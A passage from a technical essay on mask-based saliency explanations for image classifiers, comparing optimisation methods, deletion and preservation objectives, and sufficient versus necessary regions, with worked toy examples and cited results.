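6. Update the values with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, and clip any that leave the range from 0 to 1.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 300 iterations.

Adam is a variant of gradient descent that follows a running average of recent gradients and divides each step by their typical size. At a learning rate of 0.1, a mask value can cross its whole range in about ten steps if its gradient keeps the same sign. The full procedure also includes a smoothness penalty and small random shifts to prevent adversarial masks.

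The penalty $\lambda$ for each hidden cell was 0.0001. Hiding all 784 cells of the picture would add only about 0.08 to the loss, so even a modest drop in the probability outweighs the penalty for hiding a fairly large area.

### Descent on the two robins

The score for the two robins and the branch, $f = 0.9(a + b - ab) + 0.1c$, also accepts values between 0 and 1. If hiding each region costs $\lambda = 0.2$, the best mask hides both birds and keeps the branch. Its loss is 0.4 for the area plus 0.1 for the remaining score, or 0.5 in total. The gradients of the loss are

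$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0.9(1-b) - 0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0.9(1-a) - 0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -0.1$$

The branch always returns to full visibility, because its slope of 0.1 never covers its price. What happens to the birds depends on the start:

| Starting value of all three | Gradient for A and B | Final mask | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | everything visible | 1.0 |
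| 0.8 | −0.02 | everything visible | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A and B hidden, C visible | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | A and B hidden, C visible | 0.5 |

Gradient descent makes no progress from a fully visible picture, because the gradients would push the mask values up and they are already at their maximum of 1. This is a local optimum, since every small change makes the loss worse even though a much better mask exists. If both birds are hidden gradually and equally, the loss first rises from 1.0 to about 1.04 and drops below 1.0 only once each bird is more than four ninths hidden. If the two mask values start out equal, gradient descent avoids this local optimum only when they start below 7/9.

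From a start of 0.5, on the other hand, descent finds the pair that both occlusion and greedy removal missed.

The reason is clearer in a general formula. If the score is linear in each mask value separately, as this one is, the slope for A with everything but B fully visible is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = D(\{A\}) + (1-b)\,J(A,B)$$

The first term is the drop from hiding A alone, which is all that occlusion measures. The joint effect $J$ contributes in proportion to how much of B is hidden. It contributes nothing when the picture is fully visible, so the first step of gradient descent misses it, just as occlusion does. If the penalty is 0.05 per hidden region, descent from a fully visible picture hides the branch and leaves both birds, with a loss of 0.95. Hiding all three regions would reduce the loss to 0.15.

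Gradient descent can hide both birds even if only one is partly hidden at the start. With A fully visible and B at 0.5, the gradient for A is 0.25, so A begins to fade, while B begins to recover because A is still visible. For small steps, both birds end up hidden if their starting values add up to less than 14/9, or about 1.56. Starting values of 1 and 0.5 therefore lead to both being hidden, while 1 and 0.6 lead back to the fully visible picture.

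Regions that the classifier needs together cause less trouble. For the single robin with head A and body B, $g = 0.9ab + 0.1c$, the gradient for each part of the bird is 0.7 in a fully visible picture, so descent starts immediately. If $a$ and $b$ are exactly equal, they decrease together and stop when both parts are 2/9 visible, at a loss of 0.46, whereas hiding one part completely would give 0.3. Exact ties are unlikely in a real photograph, and if the values differ even slightly, descent hides one part and restores the other.

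All of this depends on how the classifier responds to partly hidden regions, which the definition of a joint effect doesn't specify. The score $0.9\max(a,b) + 0.1c$ agrees with $f$ whenever each region is fully visible or fully hidden, so the two have the same joint effects. But with this score, fading both birds by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.09 and adds only 0.04 to the penalty, so gradient descent can move away from the fully visible picture.

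A softmax can have the opposite effect. In the two-class example, each visible robin adds 5 to the raw score for "robin" and the rival class stays at 0. If a half-visible robin adds 2.5, then with both birds at 0.5 the probability of "robin" is still 0.993 and the slope for each bird is only 0.03. With a penalty of 0.2 for hiding each bird, gradient descent restores both, although hiding them would lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.9. When both birds start at the same value, descent hides them only if that value is about 0.31 or lower, so a half-hidden picture is not a safe starting point in general.

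A lower penalty per hidden cell narrows the range of starting values from which gradient descent gets stuck. If a bird covered 50 cells, hiding it at Fong and Vedaldi's penalty of 0.0001 per cell would add a total penalty of 0.005. For the score $f$, descent would then work from any mask whose cells all start at the same value below 0.994. It would still make no progress from a fully visible picture.

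### What the starting circle contributes

In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi describe trying starting masks with random values, all 0, all 0.5 and all 1. They found it best to start with a mask that roughly covers the object and already suppresses the classifier's score for it. To find one, they tried circular masks with radii up to 175 pixels, in steps of 5, then softened the edge of the one they chose. They give no figures for how much worse the other starting masks were.

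The starting circle gives descent a convenient place to begin, and it also helps the method find joint effects. The circle grows until the class score has almost vanished, so in the picture of the two robins it has to cover both birds, however far apart they are. This simple search uses no gradients, yet it finds a set of regions whose joint removal destroys the prediction before descent begins. Descent then mostly has to restore the parts of the image that didn't need hiding.

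Redundant regions can also trap the search when it starts with too much hidden. If the penalty in the robin example is raised to 0.6 per hidden region, hiding both birds gives a loss of 1.3, while leaving everything visible gives 1.0. But descent from a fully hidden picture restores only the branch. Restoring either bird alone would raise the score by 0.9 and reduce the penalty by only 0.6, so both stay hidden.

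Fong and Vedaldi also show masks that went wrong. The masks for a vestment and a passenger car cover only a small part of the object, and the mask for a picket fence highlights grass. In rare cases the optimisation did not converge. One photograph of a holster, which even people find hard to make out, caused numerical instability with several classifiers.

The mask can also start as a random pattern, as in *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019), which searches for a small region that preserves the prediction. Each mask value is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number, which keeps it between 0 and 1 without clipping. Alzantot and colleagues draw these numbers uniformly from −20 to 20, so about 90% of the mask values start below 0.12 or above 0.88. Roughly half of every object is then hidden at the start, and the slopes can reflect joint effects from the first step. However,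 Alzantot and colleagues judged the masks only by eye, so they provide no evidence on how often this start avoids a local optimum.

### Looking further ahead than the local slope

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) changes the direction of descent instead of the starting mask. Its method, I-GOS, starts with a fully visible picture. At each step, it averages the gradient of the class score at 20 points along a straight line from the current mask to one that hides the whole picture. The idea comes from integrated gradients, an older method that uses such an average directly as a heatmap. It makes sense here because the fully hidden picture is known in advance to have a low class score. The area and smoothness penalties keep their ordinary gradients.

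For the two robins, the slope for each bird grows along this line from 0 to nearly 0.9, and the average is about 0.43. This exceeds the price of 0.2, so both birds begin to fade from a fully visible start. (The printed formula differentiates with respect to the unshrunk mask, which also multiplies each slope by the fraction of the mask remaining at that point. Taken literally, it gives an average of only 0.15, and the birds stay put at a price of 0.2. A proof in the paper's supplement uses the version without this factor.)

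The average includes both what a region contributes when nearly everything else is hidden and what it contributes when everything is visible. The two-sided greedy score did too, but it failed when the classifier needed the head and body of either of two robins. The slopes for these parts are also zero at both ends of the line, but not in between. They average about 0.22 for each part of a bird, compared with 0.1 for the branch.

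I-GOS also chooses its step size by line search, trying a large step first and shrinking it until the loss falls by enough. The step size can matter as much as the direction. In the robin example, the loss falls only if both birds fade by more than four ninths in one step, and a large first step can get past the rise in loss that stops small ones.

Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with the 2017 method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The most direct test is whether it reaches a lower value of the same loss, which they report for the network VGG19 and masks of 28 by 28 cells:

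| Weights on area and smoothness | Loss, 2017 method | Loss, I-GOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 |

So on average, the 2017 method stopped at masks that were clearly not the best available. On the same network and grid, with each method at its best settings, I-GOS raised the insertion score from 0.534 to 0.570. It also lowered the deletion score, the average probability of the class as the highlighted pixels are removed in ranked order, from 0.106 to 0.090. I-GOS needed fewer steps too, converging after 13 iterations on average with ResNet-50, where a mask took 5.7 seconds instead of 14.7.

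It is less clear how much of the gain comes from integrated gradients. I-GOS also adds noise to the image and uses line search, and none of the reported comparisons replaces only the integrated gradient with the ordinary one. With a fixed step size, its insertion score fell to 0.540, only slightly above the 2017 method's, although its deletion score remained much better at 0.091.

Qi and colleagues cannot prove that their method converges, and they saw it stop at local optima in some cases. It usually works badly when the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.01 or makes a wrong prediction.

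Another change to the search is to tie neighbouring mask values together. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this in a method called MaRC, for text as well as images. It gives each pixel $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a reach $s_i$, and computes the mask value at pixel $j$ from all of them:

$$m_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{s_i}\right)\right)$$

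Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$. Changing one weight fades or restores a whole neighbourhood, and an extra term in the loss rewards extending each weight's effect over a longer distance. This should help with joint effects between adjacent regions, such as a head and a body, but distant regions, such as two birds at opposite ends of a branch, still have separate weights.

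Brinner and Zarrieß found that using an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam, was key to avoiding local optima. Momentum can carry a search past a small rise in the loss once it is moving. It would not help in the robin example if the mask started fully visible, because the gradients never push the birds' mask values in the right direction.

MaRC was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. When only the highest-ranked pixels were visible, the class probability fell by an average of 0.196 for ResNet-101, compared with 0.260 for the 2017 method. When the same pixels were hidden instead, it fell by 0.612, compared with 0.605. MaRC was also better on both measures for the transformer. But Grad-CAM, which needs no optimisation, scored 0.197 and 0.600 on ResNet-101, almost the same as MaRC. MaRC takes about a minute per picture.

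### A network that produces the masks

One can train a second network to output the mask, which avoids running a new search for every picture. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, developed this approach in parallel with Fong and Vedaldi. During training, the masking network receives a picture and outputs a mask, and the classifier scores the masked picture. The gradient then flows back through the classifier into the weights of the masking network, while the classifier stays fixed. The loss resembles the one for single masks, except that it favors a region that supports the classification when kept and weakens it when removed.

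The masking network is a U-Net, a design that first shrinks a picture into coarse features and then builds it up again to full resolution:

1. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen, computes features at five scales. The coarsest has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels.
2. The user names the class to explain. The network has learned a vector $C_s$ for each class $s$, and compares it with the features $X_{ij}$ at every coarse position. It passes on $X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^{T} C_s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so positions that don't match the class are turned down.
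3. A series of blocks doubles the resolution again and again, each time adding the ResNet features of the matching scale to recover sharp outlines.
4. The last layer outputs two numbers per position, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and the mask value is $|c_0|/(|c_0|+|c_1|)$. Dabkowski and Gal chose this unusual formula because a sigmoid did not train properly. The mask then needs a fourfold enlargement to fit the picture.

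The second step, the class selector, caused a problem in training. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, the network ignored the selector and marked whatever object dominated the picture. They therefore supplied a fake class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalised only the area of the mask. The network could minimise that penalty only by producing an empty mask for fake classes, so it had to use the selector.

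After training on 250,000 pictures, the network produces more than a hundred masks per second. Dabkowski and Gal tested the masks by drawing the tightest box around each one and comparing it with boxes that people drew around the object. A box counted as an error if the overlap was no more than half the combined area. The error rate was 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the classifier. With GoogLeNet it was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for the masks of Fong and Vedaldi and 46.3% for a box that always covered the central half of the picture.

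These numbers show that the masks outline objects well, but not that they explain the classifier better. If a dog's face is enough for the classifier to recognise the dog, a mask of the face alone explains the decision well but gives a poor bounding box for the dog. The network that explains GoogLeNet also uses features from ResNet-50, which was trained to recognise the same classes. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking network may have its own biases. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, they trained a masking network from scratch and still obtained recognisable masks.

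A masking network may avoid the local optimum in the robin example. In a training picture with one robin, that bird alone has a large effect on the classifier's output. A network that learns from such pictures to mark anything that looks like a robin will mark both birds when there are two. It then selects the right pair without having tested the pair in that picture. It would probably also mark a second bird that the classifier ignores, so it is still worth running the classifier on the result.

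In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found that much of this complexity is unnecessary. They varied one design choice at a time, with ResNet-50 as the classifier, and ended up with a two-layer masking network that takes the classifier's internal features as input and receives no class label. Features from the last two of the classifier's five blocks were enough, giving a localisation error of 36.1% on the development images, compared with 35.7% for all five blocks and 48.2% for the first block alone. Neither forcing the masks to be strictly 0 or 1 nor filling the hidden regions with generated content improved localisation.

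The network also needed very little data. With ten pictures per class, the error was 0.7 percentage points higher than after equally short training on the whole training set, and 2.7 points higher than after full training. Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten pictures from each of 1,000 classes gave better results than 125 from each of 100 classes.

This result supports the suspicion that a masking network mostly recovers object locations already encoded in the classifier's late layers. A two-layer network trained on ten examples per class is unlikely to have learned much about which combinations of regions matter. Phang and colleagues suggest that researchers should reconsider the metrics as well as the methods in light of the result.

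Phang and colleagues reached their best error on the final test, 35.8%, by continuing to train the classifier on masked pictures and training the masking network against a pool of the classifier's earlier versions. The masks then show what any such classifier could use, which they say may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. With a single fixed classifier, the error was 39.7%.

### Masks that encode the label

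Training two networks together creates another problem. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which a masking network chooses which parts of an image to show and a second network learns to predict the label from those parts. Because the masking network sees the whole image, it can predict the label itself and encode it in the shape of the mask.

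Jethani and colleagues' clearest example uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X, restricted to showing a single pixel, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The value of one pixel is almost no evidence of which digit an image shows, but L2X's two networks can use the pixel's position as a code. With 784 positions and only ten digits, one position can stand for "three" and another for "seven". When the same pixels were given to a separately trained network, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

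This behaviour can be optimal, not just an accident of training. They prove that the best solution for such a system shows at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises each additional feature.

A second flaw is that the masking network can hide a feature that matters mostly through its joint effect with others. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature decides which group of other features determines the label. The masking network can use that sign to choose the right group, then show the group and leave the deciding feature hidden. Across these datasets, L2X and a similar system, INVASE, selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

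The simplest defence is to keep the classifier fixed. The classifiers in Dabkowski and Gal's method and in Fong and Vedaldi's never train on masked pictures, so they can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues accept this distinction but object that masked pictures differ from anything Dabkowski and Gal's classifier saw in training, so its response to them may be unreliable. A masking network could also find patterns that a fixed classifier already misclassifies. Dabkowski and Gal concede this in theory but consider it difficult in practice, because one network has to produce the masks for every picture. They also switch at random between replacements for the hidden region during training, so the masking network can't adapt to any one of them.

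Jethani and colleagues' solution, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks that include each feature with a probability of one half. The shape of a random mask is independent of the label, so the predictor can't learn to read the label from it. On MNIST, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separately trained one, while INVASE reached 93.1% and 50.3%. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's masks for chest X-rays above those of the other systems.

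The random masks used to train the separate network show about 392 of MNIST's 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so its training included almost no images with only one pixel visible. Its low score for L2X is surely right, because a single pixel can't identify a digit. But its low scores for moderately small masks could partly reflect unfamiliar input.

The objection may also apply to the variant in which Phang and colleagues keep retraining the classifier, since a classifier trained on masked images could learn to infer the label from the shape of the mask. In one relevant test, they took masks from both the fixed and the retrained classifier, removed the pixels that the masks marked as most important, and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell steeply. Jethani and colleagues point out that a classifier retrained in this way can learn a code contained in the masks. If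 these masks had strongly encoded the label, the new classifiers should have been able to infer it from the shape of the holes, and accuracy should have fallen less.

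## The smallest region to remove and the smallest region to keep

A learned mask can answer two different questions about a picture. One is how much we have to hide before the classifier stops predicting the class. The other is how little we can leave visible while it still predicts it. The deletion objective, which adds a charge for hidden area to the class score, is the one for hiding. For keeping, Fong and Vedaldi wrote down a matching preservation objective:

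$$\min_m\; \lambda \sum_u m(u) - f_c(\hat{x})$$

The preservation objective penalizes visible area and rewards a high class score. The 2017 paper mostly uses deletion, while Fong and colleagues in 2019 use preservation by default.

The penalty $\lambda$ only sets the trade-off between area and score. For masks of 0s and 1s, the best deletion mask always hides the smallest region that lowers the score to a particular level, because a smaller region with an equally low score would have a lower loss. That level depends on $\lambda$. Fixing thresholds instead is often clearer. A region is then sufficient if the score stays above one threshold when only that region is visible, and destroying if the score falls below another when that region is hidden.

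Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define the same two regions in terms of the predicted class. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that yields the original class when everything else is masked, and a necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the class when masked. "Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the photograph of two robins, the pair of birds is necessary in this sense, although neither bird is necessary on its own.

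The smallest region to remove is easy to confuse with the smallest region to keep. In a passage about deletion masks, Fong and Vedaldi call the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts". But a deletion mask shows only that hiding the face is enough to lose the prediction. Finding out whether the classifier would recognise the dog from its face alone takes another run.

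### Two copies of the evidence

The deletion and preservation objectives select different regions when a picture contains the evidence twice. For the two robins, where $f = 0.9(a + b - ab) + 0.1c$, deletion has to hide both birds, since either one keeps the probability at 0.9 or more, while preservation has to keep only one. With ten robins, deletion would have to hide all ten, and one would still be enough for preservation.

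Dabkowski and Gal show this on a photograph of seals, using Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation to find both regions. The smallest sufficient region is tiny and contains parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. Dabkowski and Gal think even a person would struggle to recognise the animal from it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident that it shows a seal. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for all the seals.

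When the classifier needs several parts together, the sizes reverse. The score for the single robin with head A and body B is $g = 0.9ab + 0.1c$, so hiding the head is enough to destroy the prediction, but preserving the prediction takes both parts. The table also includes the sum $h = 0.45a + 0.45b + 0.1c$. It counts a region as sufficient if keeping only that region holds the score at 0.8 or more, and as destroying if hiding it brings the score to 0.2 or less.

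| | $f$: either bird is enough | $g$: both parts are needed | $h$: the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient region | A or B alone | A and B | A and B |
| Smallest destroying region | A and B | A or B alone | A and B |

The two masks together distinguish these three classifiers, at least in this example, which Shapley values could not do. But the thresholds have to be some distance apart. If any score below 0.8 counted as a lost prediction, hiding A alone would also be enough to lose the prediction of $h$, the plain sum, and $h$ would look like $g$.

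The choice of objective also affects whether gradient descent makes progress. Deletion on $f$ stalls at a fully visible picture, as we saw earlier, but preservation does not. With $\lambda = 0.2$, both birds begin to fade immediately, since each is redundant and adds to the penalized area. When each is about 78% visible, the slopes balance, and unless the two values are exactly equal, one bird then recovers fully while the other disappears. The result is the best possible mask, but which bird it keeps depends on a tiny difference in the starting values.

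Preservation can stall at the opposite extreme, a fully hidden picture. This happens on $g$ because revealing a little of the head does not raise the score while the body is hidden. Fong and colleagues start their preservation masks with everything visible, which avoids this problem in both examples.

### How the two kinds of region are linked

For a single threshold $t$, a region $K$ is sufficient if $v(K) \ge t$, and a region $H$ is destroying if $v(N \setminus H) < t$. If hiding more of the picture never raises the score, then $H$ is destroying exactly when it shares at least one cell with every sufficient region.

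1. Suppose $H$ misses some sufficient region $K$. Then all of $K$ is still visible when $H$ is hidden, so $v(N \setminus H) \ge v(K) \ge t$, and $H$ does not destroy the prediction.
2. Suppose $H$ does not destroy the prediction. Then $v(N \setminus H) \ge t$, so the visible remainder $N \setminus H$ is itself a sufficient region, and $H$ misses it.

In the earlier picture with three regions, A alone scores 0.85, B and C together score 0.95, and B or C alone scores 0.40. At a threshold of 0.8, the minimal sufficient regions are A alone and B with C. Any destroying region must contain A and at least one of B and C, so the smallest ones have two cells.

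A deletion mask considers regions jointly because it has to break every sufficient combination in the picture at once, including ones nobody has listed. If a picture has five sufficient regions, no two of which share a cell, the mask must hide at least five cells, one from each region. If hiding a single cell destroys the prediction, every sufficient region contains that cell.

If the thresholds differ, say 0.8 for sufficient and 0.2 for destroyed, the result holds in only one direction. A destroying region still overlaps every sufficient region, but removing a region that overlaps them all only guarantees a score below 0.8, not one as low as 0.2.

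### When hiding something raises the score

The first step of the proof assumes that hiding never raises the score, but real classifiers violate this assumption. Fong and Vedaldi found a counterexample in a photograph of a truck, where another heatmap method, contrastive excitation backprop, had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box over the bumper raised the softmax probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box placed according to the learned mask lowered it substantially.

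One possible explanation is that the bumper was evidence for a rival class. Removing it could then raise the truck's probability without changing the truck's raw score, the value before the softmax. But hiding part of an image can also raise the raw score. Fong and colleagues found that keeping about 15% of a porcupine photograph gave a higher raw score than showing all of it.

The same paper also reports evidence in the other direction, but it shows much less than the proof needs. Fong and colleagues tested whether the score rises steadily with the area that the mask keeps, and found that it did for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. The test compares only the best mask found at each size, not every region with every larger region that contains it. It also covers only sizes below the one at which the kept region first matches the whole picture's score. With the paper's default sizes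 of 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, an image that reaches that point at 10% has only one smaller size, so it passes automatically.

Kelly and Chockler give a more direct counterexample with ResNet-50. They took a photograph of a ladybug and extracted a small set of pixels that the classifier still labels "ladybug" when the rest of the picture is black. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The classifier labels the full photograph "ladybug" again, with a confidence of 0.46.

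The link between the two kinds of region fails in this case. If we hide everything except the sufficient pixels and the few added ones, the classifier predicts "eft". Hiding this region therefore destroys the original prediction, even though the region contains none of the sufficient pixels.

A stricter definition restores the link. A region is robustly sufficient if the classifier keeps the class whenever that region is visible, whatever else is visible or hidden. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for any classifier, explanations that hold across such contexts overlap every necessary explanation. A weaker converse also holds. If $H$ overlaps every robustly sufficient region, then $N \setminus H$ is not robustly sufficient, so the classifier must lose the class on some picture that shows $N \setminus H$ and perhaps part of $H$. Some part of $H$ is therefore destroying, though $H$ as a whole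 may not be.

Verifying an ordinary sufficient region takes one run of the classifier, while verifying a robust one requires testing every combination of the remaining regions. Kelly and Chockler show that the decision problems for their explanation types are co-NP-complete, and they use approximations in practice.

Learned masks are still useful without the assumption. The second step of the proof doesn't depend on it, so removing a region that overlaps every sufficient region always destroys the prediction. But a region whose removal destroys the prediction may not overlap every sufficient region. A small deletion mask suggests that the sufficient regions share some cells, but only further runs of the classifier can confirm it.

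### Scoring the kept and the hidden part together

Dabkowski and Gal wanted a region that does well in both roles. Their loss, which they use to train the masking network, has four terms:

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 TV(m) + \lambda_2 AV(m) - \log f_c\bigl(\Phi(m)\bigr) + \lambda_3 f_c\bigl(\Phi(1-m)\bigr)^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $f_c$ is the softmax probability, and $\Phi(m)$ is the picture with mask $m$ applied.

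- $TV(m)$, the total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and favours smooth masks.
- $AV(m)$ is the average mask value, so it charges for the visible area.
- The logarithm penalises a low probability when only the chosen region is visible. It pushes hard while the class is unlikely and gently once the classifier is confident.
- The last term penalises any probability that remains when the chosen region is hidden and the rest is shown.

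In the last term, the weight $\lambda_3$ is 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ is 0.3. Lowering the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by about 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent. The exponent therefore pushes the optimisation to remove the last traces of evidence.

A combined objective depends heavily on its area penalty, because showing the whole picture preserves the prediction and hiding the whole picture normally destroys it. In Dabkowski and Gal's printed settings, $\lambda_2$ is 0.001 and the average mask value is at most 1, so the penalty for selecting the entire picture would be at most 0.001. Their masks are tight, which suggests that the terms were scaled differently in training.

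Fong and colleagues fix the area instead and maximise a simple difference, which they call the hybrid:

$$f_c\bigl(\Phi(m)\bigr) - f_c\bigl(\Phi(1-m)\bigr)$$

This removes the need to balance a weight on area against the score. For the two robins at a size of two regions, the hybrid is 0.8 for the pair of birds and 0.1 for one bird with the branch. Preservation alone would choose one bird and the branch at that size, because together they score 1.0. The hybrid therefore improves on preservation by including the second copy of the evidence. It improves on deletion in the case of $g$, where it selects both the head and the body instead of only one.

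But the hybrid has the same value for $f$, $g$ and $h$, whichever regions the mask keeps. In all three cases, keeping one bird scores −0.1, keeping both scores 0.8 and keeping the branch scores −0.8. A hybrid mask therefore finds the regions that matter in these examples, but it doesn't show whether they can replace one another, are needed together or have effects that add up. Finding that out requires scoring the kept part and the remainder separately, or running deletion and preservation as two searches.

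*iGOS++* (2020), by Khorram and colleagues, extends I-GOS, which follows averaged gradients towards the fully hidden picture. iGOS++ learns two masks at once, an approach Khorram and colleagues call bilateral perturbation. Hiding the region marked by the first mask should destroy the prediction, and showing only the region marked by the second should preserve it. The method then multiplies the masks. The product is 0 wherever either mask is 0, so the final region includes everything that either mask marks. The product must also meet both the deletion and preservation objectives. Training one mask on the sum of these objectives gave worse results. Unlike I-GOS, iGOS++ requires the highlighted region to support the prediction by itself.

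They applied it to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the network sometimes relied on characters printed on the image. In one case the mask marked a letter "R", and showing the network only the top 6% of pixels was enough for a probability of 43%. A later review by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), notes that Grad-CAM, with its coarse resolution, had pointed only to the chest area.

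Showing the letter with little else tests how far it can support the diagnosis without the lungs, whereas hiding it would test whether the prediction depends on it in that X-ray. After the researchers cleaned the data, recall (the share of true cases that the network detects) rose from 91.85% to 94.49%. Precision stayed about the same, although the researchers claim in the paper's abstract that both improved.

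Kelly and Chockler find a combined region without gradients. They rank the pixels, then add them one by one to a blank picture while removing the same pixels from the original. They stop when the classifier assigns the original class to the first picture with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second, and they call the resulting region a complete explanation. When they removed this region from a photograph of a colobus monkey, the classifier labelled the picture a guenon, another monkey. The classifier apparently relied on the region, around the muzzle, to distinguish the two species.

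Requiring an explanation to be complete also narrows the possible answers. If hiding part of the image never raises the score, any two complete explanations must overlap, because keeping either one alone preserves the classification and removing either one destroys it. Two preservation masks need not overlap.

### One mask, several sufficient regions

The main objection to explaining a prediction with one mask is that the mask can be correct about what it shows and still mislead readers about the whole prediction. A preservation mask for the two robins shows one bird, and someone who sees only that mask may conclude that the classifier ignored the other.

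Fong and colleagues argue that a single mask of the smallest sufficient size is informative about many others, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. This holds only if the search has found the true optimum, which gradient descent can't guarantee. Even then, the mask doesn't show whether other regions of equal or slightly larger size would also reach that score.

How common such alternatives are is an empirical question, and Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tried to answer it by direct search on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each picture into 7 by 7 patches and looked for minimal sets that kept the probability given by VGGNet at 90% or more of its original value. Their beam search works like this:

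1. Start with the highest-ranked patches of an existing heatmap, each as a separate candidate set.
2. Extend every set by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on all the extended sets, and keep the best 3 or 15 of them, depending on the version.
4. Repeat until the sets reach the required probability.

This search is greedy but keeps several candidates, so one poor early choice no longer determines the result. It can still miss a combination of patches that only helps once all of them are present.

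For about 80% of the images, the search found a sufficient set of 10 patches or fewer, a fifth of the picture. At the same size, the Grad-CAM and I-GOS heatmaps were sufficient for only about 50%. I-GOS learns its mask by gradient search, which evidently missed some small sufficient regions on this coarse grid.

With the wider beam, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient sets per image if the sets may not overlap and 4.51 if they may share one patch, which they round to two and five. The first average is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which lists only one non-overlapping set for 79% of images. The table of averages also lists two as the most common number, when the 79% figure would make it one. A cautious reading is that the search found more than one non-overlapping set for at least 18% of the images. The true share could be higher, because the search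 follows a single heatmap and can miss regions, and the wider beam did find more than the narrow one.

Shitole and colleagues present the alternatives as a structured attention graph. Up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible, are at the top. Each downward arrow removes one patch and leads to a smaller set with its own probability, and branching stops when that probability falls below 40%. The graph shows that several regions are enough and how much each one depends on its parts.

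They describe the logic as an "or" of "ands". For the picture with three regions, the class survives if A is visible, or if B and C both are. Equivalently, as in the proof above, the class is lost if A is hidden and so is B or C. Both their description and the proof assume that showing more of the image never lowers the score. They call this assumption reasonable, but the ladybug example contradicts it.

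In a user study, 60 students each saw ten pictures, along with two partly covered versions of each, and predicted which version the classifier would score higher. Students given the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for those given I-GOS heatmaps, 5.3 for those given Grad-CAM, and 5 expected from guessing. In its review, the group reports that accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with the graphs and suggests that single heatmaps may have misled people.

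The test suits the graphs, though, because they show the classifier's scores for partly covered versions of the picture, which is close to what participants were asked about. Participants could also click on an option to highlight the matching parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without the clicking, and also when only the top-level sets were shown. A list of sufficient regions thus helped less than seeing how the score changes as patches disappear. Even without the clicking, participants scored significantly higher with the graphs than with either heatmap.

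Another line of work starts from the theory of causation. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) also defines an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels and notes that an image can have several. To find one, the method ranks pixels by responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other pixels that must be hidden first for hiding this pixel to change the class.

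For whole regions, each of the two robins has a responsibility of 1/2, because hiding one makes the other decisive. The branch has 0 because it never decides the class. With ten robins, each has 1/10 and the branch still has 0, even though the branch's Shapley value was higher than any robin's. For the robin whose head and body are both needed, each part has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility is therefore above zero for redundant regions, even when hiding any one of them alone has no effect.

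Computing responsibility exactly is intractable, so the tool splits the image into four parts, tests combinations of them, and subdivides only the parts that matter. It averages the results over several random splits, then adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original class again. If the image shows two equally responsible birds, the ranking could mix pixels from both.

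In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) extended the approach to return several explanations, arguing that a single one "severely limits insight" into the classifier. The current tool, ReX, introduced in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), does this by using "spotlights", ten by default, to search different parts of the responsibility map. In the peacock example on the *Multiple Explanations* page of ReX's documentation, a small piece of the tail is enough for the classifier to assign the class, and the tool looks for other sufficient regions.

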